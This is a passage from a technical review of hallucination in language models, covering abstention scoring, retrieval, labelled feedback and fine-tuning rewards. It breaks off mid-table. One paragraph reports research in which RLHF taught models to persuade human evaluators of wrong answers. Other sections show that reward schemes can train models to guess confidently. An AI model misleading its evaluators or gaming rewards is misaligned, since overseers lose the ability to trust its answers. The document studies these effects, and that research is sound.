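The journal version shows how a simple remedy fares under this kind of grading. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, gave the first answer if they did, and abstained otherwise. The figures below are percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and net scores, so rounding may shift them by a point.

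| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and seven fewer right ones. Its accuracy fell, as did that of the other three models, but all four improved under scoring that deducts a point for each wrong answer. A developer who selects models by accuracy would therefore reject a remedy that cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds.

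### What lookup adds

Retrieval can give the model information that it did not have. Subhabrata Majumdar, a decision scientist, offers a way to measure the effect. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y before anyone sees the input X, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that X removes. Processing X cannot add information about Y, so a model that has only X cannot exceed R*, however large it is.

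If a person's birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, the uncertainty is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. R* is 0 when the input gives only a name that reveals nothing about the date, and 1 when it also includes a page that states the date.

Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a part that more context could remove and a part that would remain because the right answer is a matter of taste. Creative writing has both. Factual questions have only the first, so retrieval could in principle raise their ceiling to 1.

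Lookup counts against the ceiling claim for any rare fact that someone has written down, although the formula leaves out the ways a search can fail. If nobody recorded a birthday, lookup cannot help, but a person with the same sources would not know it either.

### What labelled errors add

Feedback can provide statements labeled as false, which ordinary text mostly lacks. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies how much such labels help a detector, a program that must decide whether a language model hallucinates.

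In this setting, the true statements form a set K. The detector is given a list of candidate sets that includes K, but isn't told which one K is. The list can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. At each step the detector receives another true statement and can check whether the model would produce any statement it chooses. It then judges whether everything the model can produce is true. It succeeds if, from some point on, its judgment is always right.

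Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed exactly when a program could identify K from the same true statements. E. Mark Gold studied this identification problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin determined in 1980 which collections allow a solution. Very few do, because true statements never rule out a larger set that also contains them.

An invented example shows why. A model declares all serial numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) genuine. Either they all are, or only those up to some maximum are. The detector receives only genuine numbers, possibly with repeats.

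1. Show the detector the number 1 over and over. It must at some point conclude that the model hallucinates, because 1 may be the only genuine number.
2. Now show it 2 over and over. It must reach that verdict again, because the maximum may be 2.
3. Continue with 3, 4 and every later number.

Over the whole sequence, the detector receives every number, so all of them are genuine and the model has made no mistake. Yet the detector has reported errors infinitely often and never settled on the right verdict. The same sequence causes any detector to fail.

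Some collections do allow detection. If the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right set. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as an example where detection is impossible, but their theorem does not depend on it.

Labelled errors remove the obstacle. In the second version of the problem, every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, true or false. The detector flags the model as soon as it finds a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce. If 500 is the highest genuine serial number, 501 eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector flags a model that would produce it. The detector never flags a model that makes no errors, because no such statement exists. This works for every countable collection.

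*Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) proves that a learner can identify the true language from any countable collection of languages if it can check whether strings of its choice belong to the true language. The time this takes may depend on which language is the true one.

In this setting, labelled errors give a model information that no amount of additional true text would, so feedback can in principle make a task possible when pretraining alone cannot. These results weaken the idea that feedback can only bring a model closer to its training data.

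The positive result is much less useful in practice because its setting is idealised. The detector works through a complete answer key, much as the error-free system at the start of this section relied on its table, rather than generalising from its examples. It also has unlimited time and computing power. A real detector has none of these advantages, so the possibility proof doesn't show that one would work. The same advantages strengthen the impossibility proof, because a detector that fails with them would also fail without them.

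The setting also has no prompts, and the detector gives a single yes or no for the whole model. One falsehood among a billion possible outputs is enough to classify the model as hallucinating. Nearly every real model would get that verdict, and a user could not use it to check whether a particular answer is true. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it could handle incorrect ones.

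They also see their theorem as support for RLHF. It supports RLHF only loosely, because it requires labels that mark statements as true or false, and RLHF collects preferences. A judge who does not know when a bridge was built cannot label the wrong date, "1874", as false.

Even accurate labels help little with arbitrary facts. Labelling one guess at a birthday "false" still leaves 364 possible dates. OpenAI compares the problem to training an image classifier on photos of pets labelled with the pets' birthdays. The classifier would keep making errors, however good the algorithm, because nothing in a photo reveals the date. Negative labels are much more useful when errors follow a pattern, such as a common misconception or a faulty method of calculation.

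### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are unreliable for a reason that has nothing to do with rare facts. He presented the argument at New York University in September 2025, in slides that the marketing news site PPC Land reported on. His target is autoregressive models, the kind that write token by token. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the other tokens. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

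P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would therefore get almost two-thirds of its 1,000-token answers wrong. At 5,000 tokens, fewer than 1% of its answers would be correct.

Training can lower the per-token error rate, e. At e = 0.0001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer is correct only 37% of the time. As long as e is above zero, better training only increases the length at which answers fail. LeCun's slides describe the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

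The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) accepts in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda identifies three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from an error.

Whether errors are independent matters because clustered errors affect fewer answers. If a model averages one error per thousand-token answer and the errors are independent, about 37% of answers have no errors. If the errors come in groups of ten with the same overall average, there is one group per ten answers on average, and about 90% of answers have no errors.

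Recovery matters even more. A model that reasons step by step can write down a wrong intermediate result, notice the mistake and correct it before it gives its final answer. Miranda proposes a model with two states to represent this. At each token, an answer that is on track goes off track with probability e, and an answer that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance. If s is the share of time spent off track, then (1 − s)e = sr, which gives

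s = e / (e + r).

With e = 0.001, the results depend heavily on r:

| Chance of repair per token, r | Off track in the long run | On track after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% |

The first row is LeCun's case. In the other rows, the error share levels off instead of rising to 100%. A repair rate of only 1% per token raises the share of thousand-token answers that end on track from 37% to 91%.

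LeCun's formula gives the chance that the model never makes an error, while the two-state model gives the chance that it is on track at a particular point. The second is more relevant when a user needs only the final result of a long calculation. In a long report, though, a false sentence on page 2 still misleads the reader even if the model is back on track by page 3, unless the model goes back and corrects it.

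The repair rate r also varies with the type of question. A wrong step in algebra often leads to a contradiction that the model can detect, but a wrong birthday usually doesn't, so r may be close to zero for birthdays unless the model looks them up. Retrieval and automatic checkers can therefore both raise r.

A checker can help even if a model can never recover from an error within a single attempt. Suppose a model has a 37% chance of writing a correct thousand-token proof, and software can recognise a correct one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. LeCun could reasonably reply that a model with a checker is already a redesigned system, but the ceiling claim is about models with corrective layers, so the example still counts against it.

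Majumdar defends a version of the compounding argument. He argues that an error makes further errors more likely because it changes the text on which later tokens depend, so long answers can fail even faster than LeCun's formula predicts. He does not count harmless differences, such as synonyms, as errors. But he counts an error only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it cannot get back to the right answer, which excludes by definition the repairs that are in dispute. The condition in his proposition is also reversed, since it puts the error rate at most at ε and the conclusion requires at least ε. Majumdar agrees that checkers and context added while the model is writing can slow the decline.

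Measuring how success falls with length could show which description fits better. Miranda proposes such a test for models that work with a checker, but gives no results.

### What theory leaves to measurement

In theory, a model can avoid false answers by abstaining, but the theory does not determine how many right answers it would withhold. One comparison by Kalai and colleagues gives an idea of how many. On SimpleQA without special instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. When told that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, so it had lost little by abstaining.

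Other models abstained less effectively. Without the consistency check, all four models in the earlier table scored below zero at stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The other unknown is the quality of the feedback. Suppose a judge recognises every right answer but also accepts a share w of the wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, a model trained on these judgements maximises its expected score by answering whenever

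q > (t − w) / (1 − w).

With t = 0.75 and a perfect judge, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. If the judge accepts half of all wrong answers, the threshold drops to 50%. If the judge accepts three-quarters of them, the threshold drops to zero and the model should always guess, despite the three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders do sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

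## Experiments on fine-tuning with feedback

The effect of feedback on error depends on what is rewarded. Since 2022, researchers have fine-tuned models with rewards based on human preferences, feedback from other models, answer keys and checks against retrieved documents. Some of these rewards cut wrong answers by more than half, while others made models make up more information.

### Early results with human preferences

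The first prominent product of RLHF was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts and ranked the model's answers. The developers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then used the rankings for RLHF. On tasks where answers should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

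The drop in made-up information may not be due to the rankings, because the intermediate model, which had only imitated the contractors' examples, made up information even less often than InstructGPT did. These tasks also test whether a model keeps to a text in its prompt, which is easier than recalling a rare fact.

Ouyang and colleagues give two different accounts of how much InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In their introduction, they say that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvements "small but significant". The doubling cannot hold for every model size, because the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. GPT-4 improved more clearly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its base model was only slightly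 better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data included TruthfulQA questions, so familiarity with the test could explain part of the gain.

Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. OpenAI measured the probability the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the finished model's confidence matched much less well.

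OpenAI has long since replaced both models, and later work suggests that developers can repair this kind of damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) covers two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Both were poorly calibrated after direct preference optimisation, and further fine-tuning aimed at calibration improved them.

### Judges who cannot check the answer

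InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a contractor would prefer about 72% of the time, or 70% for contractors whose rankings it had not seen. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* explains that optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model improves it at first and then makes it worse. A more accurate reward model would still reward wrong answers if the human judges approved of them.

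*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training against an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answer was wrong, in both question answering and programming. To test whether the imperfect reward caused this, the researchers replaced it with a perfect one, which gave credit to an answer only if it was correct and to a program only if it passed every unit test.

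The models then gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the perfect reward gave the model no incentive to explain its answers well. Evaluators found its explanations unconvincing and tended to mark themselves as unsure. A developer who judged the two methods by human approval would therefore see little reason to choose the more truthful one.

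Raters can be told to reward humility rather than confidence, as OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to do. The model tended to hedge, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that these instructions were partly responsible. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It could still accept a nonsensical premise, and it offered several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating.

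Models used as judges have similar weaknesses. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to earn higher ratings from another model, which scored overall quality on a ten-point scale. The share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by just 0.1 points, because detail affected the rating more.

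### Training on unfamiliar facts

Developers usually start fine-tuning by training the model to reproduce answers that people wrote, before they collect any judgements. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, is mathematically a kind of reinforcement learning in which only the exact reference answer earns a reward. If the person who wrote the answer knew a birthday that the model does not, training rewards the model for stating a date it has no basis for.

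In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate on other questions rose in proportion.

One possible explanation is that the model learns to always answer. Earlier work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) fits this idea, since fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they had trained on. Another is that the model runs out of capacity and new facts displace old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found more support for a third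 explanation, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things.

The researchers first reproduced the effect with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know, then tested it on facts it knew well that were not in the training set. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out of the training set, accuracy ended at 96%.

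To distinguish between the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every fact in both sets, up to a million of them. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts with realistic names, but never by more than four points with random identifiers. If the cause were a general habit of answering or a general lack of capacity, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

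With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two kinds of partly random names, and 10.3 points for realistic names.

The researchers explain this by treating the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. When training links Bergadena to Greece, it also changes the scores of possible answers for Milan:

change in score = learning rate × answer term × ρ.

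The answer term depends on which answers are involved, and ρ measures how much the representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap. If ρ is near zero, Milan is safe. Otherwise Milan moves a little towards Greece, and enough such changes can outweigh its link to Italy. Over M new facts, the risk of forgetting grows with M × (average ρ²), so doubling the overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues say their account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not the exact amount.

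They also tested two remedies. The first was to update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freeze the rest. Accuracy on the old facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. The second was self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about two points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. This penalty is closely related to the one that RLHF uses to limit drift from the starting model.

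The remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a realistic set of instructions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a set of known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. A model used as a judge also chose the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often. These experiments covered only small models and facts they had already learned well. They show that developers can largely avoid one source of error, but not that fine-tuning can fill gaps in a model's knowledge of obscure subjects.

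### Answer keys that reward guessing

Scoring answers against a key removes the problem of persuasive wrong answers, but it can also train a model never to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, using a program to reward correct final answers. They then gave the models problems with no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know.

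Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell similarly for the other models, and three of the four ended up declining 1% or fewer. In one problem, someone erased a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the model had to identify it from the average of the rest. The problem did not make clear where the list began or how long it was. The model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

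As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from ordinary problems, for example by deleting a condition. The reward became

- 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem,
- 1 for "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem,
- 0 for everything else.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show both the benefit and the drawback. The figures are percentages, and the first two rows show how often the model correctly declined to answer.

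| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | 8 | 85 |
| Unanswerable competition problems | 2 | 90 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90 | 85 |
| MATH-500 | 72 | 72 |
| Olympiad problems | 25 | 23 |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems) | 23 | 19 |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 57 | 50 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points over the five tests of answerable problems, and the AMC score fell by an eighth, though Shi and colleagues call the loss minimal. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline to answer until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. When they made up 50%, a Llama model's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

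Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% did not meet the standard for an unanswerable problem. A model that correctly solved a mislabelled problem would have received no reward.

The remedy also leaves some incentive to guess, since "I don't know" still gets no reward when a problem has an answer that the model cannot find. The training therefore teaches a model to identify defective questions, but does not directly teach it to respond "I don't know" when a sound question is too hard.

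### Rewards for avoiding false statements

Chen and colleagues designed a reward that does favour admitting ignorance. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, compares each answer with web pages retrieved in advance for that prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer for contradictions with the most relevant passages. If it finds none, the reward is 1. If it finds any, the reward is 0, even for a single false detail in a long biography. The model being trained has no access to the pages and must answer from its own weights.

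"I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward. Under the scoring rules described earlier, this would set the confidence threshold at 100%, and a model could succeed by declining every question. The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages this. With reward r, penalty strength β and starting probabilities π₀, the ideal result for a single question is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r/β).

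Training multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor, so right answers and abstentions keep their relative odds as wrong answers disappear. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer 60% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. With the wrong answers gone, it would be right 86% of the time and abstain 14% of the time. If it started at 2% right, 88% wrong and 10% abstaining, it would abstain 83% of the time. On a new question the model has no checker, so it has to rely on its own signs of uncertainty.

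Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They tested long answers with biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and measured the share of claims that the evidence did not support. For short answers they used PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. On both tests, they measured the share of all questions that the models answered wrongly. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

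| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong, PopQA | Wrong, GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 61.9 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 53.4 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Share of supported claims as reward | 40.6 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

The binary reward hardly changed the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges how helpful answers are, but a reward based on the share of supported claims lowered it by 12.5 points. A model can raise that share by adding true but irrelevant statements or by making only general statements. Average performance on ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and coding, was 61.6 before training with the binary reward and 62.2 afterwards.

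This record looks a little better than it should because Chen and colleagues used these ten tests to choose the model as well as to evaluate it. They stopped training if performance on any of the tests fell by more than 10%. When the drift penalty was too weak, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers.

### Three ways to lower an error rate

A model can make fewer errors by getting more answers right, by abstaining, or by writing shorter answers with fewer claims. The PopQA result comes almost entirely from abstention. The shares of right answers below are calculated from the published accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

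| PopQA, % of questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4 | 18.0 | −2.4 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | −44.4 |
| Abstained | 8.4 | 55.2 | +46.8 |

The trained model gave slightly fewer right answers than before. When the researchers told both versions to guess rather than withhold an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so training had not changed the model's knowledge much. The model had become better at detecting when it was likely to be wrong. Only about five of every 100 answers it newly withheld would have been right.

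This is a fall from 89% to 33% in the hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues use. But the model was still wrong on 60% of the questions it answered. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Abstention reduced right answers more on GPQA, from about 49% to 44%, as the model's abstention rate rose from about 1% to 27.5%. The model would have answered roughly one in six of the newly withheld questions correctly.

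The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of false claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the model had cut claims at random to reach the same length, it would have kept about four correct claims and nearly ten false ones.

It is harder to get more right answers without retrieval, but Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) managed it to some extent in *Beyond Math and Code*. Their training rewards correct final answers and also scores each sentence by how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. A pair that never appears together subtracts 0.2 points, and one that appears together at least 20 times adds 0.1. Looking up a count takes much less computation than having a model check each sentence.

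Accuracy rose for all six models on all five tests of factual questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 27.6% on PopQA and from 3.0% to 4.9% on SimpleQA. The average gain across models was smallest on SimpleQA, at 2.3 points. Some of the improvement may have come from extra guessing, because the training penalised refusals as heavily as wrong answers.

This method fits the ceiling claim's description of feedback unusually well, since it rewards a model for staying close to what people have already written. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 81% were correct when the pair appeared together at least 20 times, but only 24% were correct when it never did. The counts are informative, but the reward also penalises the correct 24%, which are often rare facts a user might need.

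### Rewards for complete answers

A reward that only penalizes false statements does not encourage a model to include anything difficult. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried to correct this with rubrics, checklists of what a good answer to each question should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists, and a third model merged them. Required points count for up to 0.8 of the coverage score, C. Optional points can add the other 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required point.

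The full reward was

0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R,

where G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. An answer that covers all the required points without any unsupported sentence earns 0.82, leaving R aside. One unsupported sentence reduces that to 0.32. A safe answer that covers only one of five required points earns 0.56, so caution still pays more than completeness with one mistake, though less than completeness with none.

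The researchers compared this reward with simpler ones on two open models. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only (G) | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only (C) | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

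The reward for support alone nearly doubled the share of answers without an unsupported sentence, but some of this gain came from brevity, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to fail. If claims failed independently and at the original rate, going from 16.0 to 11.7 claims per answer would by itself raise the share from 21% to about 32%, roughly half of the improvement. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster and the figures are averages over four different tests.

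The other model, a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, became even more cautious when rewarded for support alone. It made 8.6 claims per answer instead of 19.4, and its coverage fell from 36% to 16%. The combined reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 38% and coverage from 36% to 46%, with slightly fewer claims than before. A model can therefore become both more accurate and more informative on these tests, although more than 60% of this model's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence.

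Developers have begun to use this kind of reward in products. *KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a model on Tencent's advertising platform that answers questions about users' behaviour. The reward subtracts points for four kinds of error. It also adds a bonus for completeness, so that the model can't avoid errors just by leaving information out.

### Questions unlike the training questions

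Learning to abstain seems to carry over fairly well to new kinds of questions. Chen and colleagues trained their model on prompts from ordinary conversations, but it also learned to abstain on the quite different questions in PopQA and GPQA. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 1% of the time on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?". When Shi and colleagues included unanswerable mathematics problems in the training, it declined 94% of the time.

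That second result does not show whether the model would still answer a factual question that it could get right. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can make it less helpful on others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding support alone halved Qwen3-4B's success at creative writing. It also lowered the model's score on CL-bench, which checks answers against detailed lists of requirements, from 12.6% to 9.0%. With the combined reward, both models did better than their starting versions on both tests. But these tests measure how well an answer meets a request, so they do not show that factual accuracy carries over.

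Wang and colleagues found that none of the rewards they tried improved closed-book biographies. The share of biographies with every sentence supported stayed near zero for every version of both models. The researchers attribute this to the original models' limited knowledge of the people, which the training did not address. They suggest that improvement would require more knowledge of those people, retrieval, or training designed for closed-book answers.

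Chen and colleagues also excluded from training many of the subjects that matter most for rare facts. They discarded any prompt for which they found fewer than three web documents, because sparse evidence made checking unreliable. The model could still learn a general habit of caution from better-documented subjects, as its PopQA results suggest. But on a subject with almost no documents, this kind of checker has little to compare an answer with, and it gives full reward to any false statement the documents do not contradict.

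## Experiments on retrieval

Human feedback can teach a model not to guess a birthday it doesn't know, but the model needs a document containing the date to answer the question. Researchers have measured how often a search finds the right document and how often the model then answers correctly.

### Four ways to fail

Most retrieval failures fall into four kinds: the search misses the right document, it finds incomplete or contradictory documents, the model misreads a sufficient document, or the model adds claims of its own.

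For short factual questions, a simple formula covers the first three. If s is the share of questions for which the retrieved passages are sufficient, then

accuracy = s × (accuracy with sufficient passages) + (1 − s) × (accuracy without).

A hypothetical system finds passages sufficient to answer 90% of questions. It answers 97% of those questions correctly and 30% of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.903, or about 90%.

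Out of every 1,000 questions, this system fails on 27 of the 900 with sufficient passages and 70 of the 100 without. Accuracy would reach 93% if the reader made no mistakes on sufficient passages, or 97% if the search always found sufficient passages and the extra questions were no harder for the reader. If the system instead abstained whenever its passages were insufficient, it would lose 30 right answers and avoid 70 wrong ones, leaving 87.3% of questions answered correctly and 2.7% incorrectly.

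### One passage from Wikipedia

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) created PopQA, the test of mostly obscure facts from the fine-tuning experiments, for a study of retrieval called *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote the test's 14,000 questions by filling in templates such as "In what city was [name] born?" from a public database. They measured how well known each subject was by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

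Without retrieval, larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on questions about well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right, compared with 16% for a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters. With retrieval, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on these questions.

The retrieval was crude by current standards, since the system gave the model only the top-ranked paragraph. It still raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41% over the whole test. Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions but made correct answers wrong on another 10%, for a net gain of seven points.

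Mallen and colleagues also published how often the paragraph contained the right answer in each of these groups. The figures below, calculated from those rates, show the paragraph's effect.

| Paragraph | Share of questions | Right without it | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Did not contain it | 58% | 22% | 10% |

Retrieving a useless paragraph cut GPT-3's accuracy by about half. Accuracy fell most on questions about well-known subjects because GPT-3 could often answer them without retrieval, so the paragraph added little and could mislead it. On those questions, retrieval made no difference or lowered accuracy.

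The researchers therefore tried searching only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. The best version, which also used some background passages written by GPT-3, answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. GPT-3's answers with and without the paragraph were both wrong on 49% of questions, so always picking the better one would have given 51%.

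### Why search fails on rare names

Many search systems compare embeddings. The network that produces them also learned from text, so it can have the same weakness as the language model. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer to PopQA questions. The table gives these percentages for word matching, two ordinary embedding systems and RPDR, the paper's own system.

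| Search method | Rarest subjects | Intermediate | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

NV-Embed found the answer for nine in ten questions about common subjects but just over half of those about the rarest. On the rarest subjects, it did worse than BM25, a much older method that only compares words. The first part of the ceiling claim, that error is higher where training data are scarce, is true of some search systems too.

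For example, when asked where John XIX was born, Contriever returned a page about John X of Antioch, who was born in Latakia, Syria. John XIX was a pope from Rome. Both names were rare in the network's training data, and its embedding mostly captured the common word "John".

Zhang and colleagues repaired some of this with extra training, in three steps:

1. They generated about 86,000 questions on little-viewed Wikipedia subjects.
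2. They converted each question to an embedding and had a second network try to reconstruct the text from it.
3. They trained the search system on about 22,000 questions that the second network could reconstruct well.

The second step filters out names that the embedding cannot represent, because training on them tends to damage what the system has already learned. When the same number of questions was picked at random, the system found 66.8% of answers on the rarest subjects instead of 74.5%.

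The new system still missed a quarter of the questions. The researchers examined 50 failures and attributed 72% to names with complex forms or unusual characters. Another 24% came from ambiguous questions, such as who created "Finale", which is the title of both an album and a song. Word matching works better for unusual names, and a program that chose between the two methods for each question raised the success rate to 79.1%.

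These gains may not carry over fully to real users' questions, because the researchers built their training questions in much the same way as PopQA's. On EntityQuestions, a similar test, RPDR found the answers to 54.6% of questions about the rarest subjects, compared with 49.3% for the best competing method.

### Passages that do not suffice

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient.

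By this definition, a sufficient passage can be wrong. For example, one test question asks how many food allergens must be labelled in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023, so an older page would give a clear but outdated number, and a model that read it perfectly would still answer incorrectly.

People labelled 115 difficult sets of questions and passages, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient. One question therefore changes its group's result by about two percentage points.

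| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
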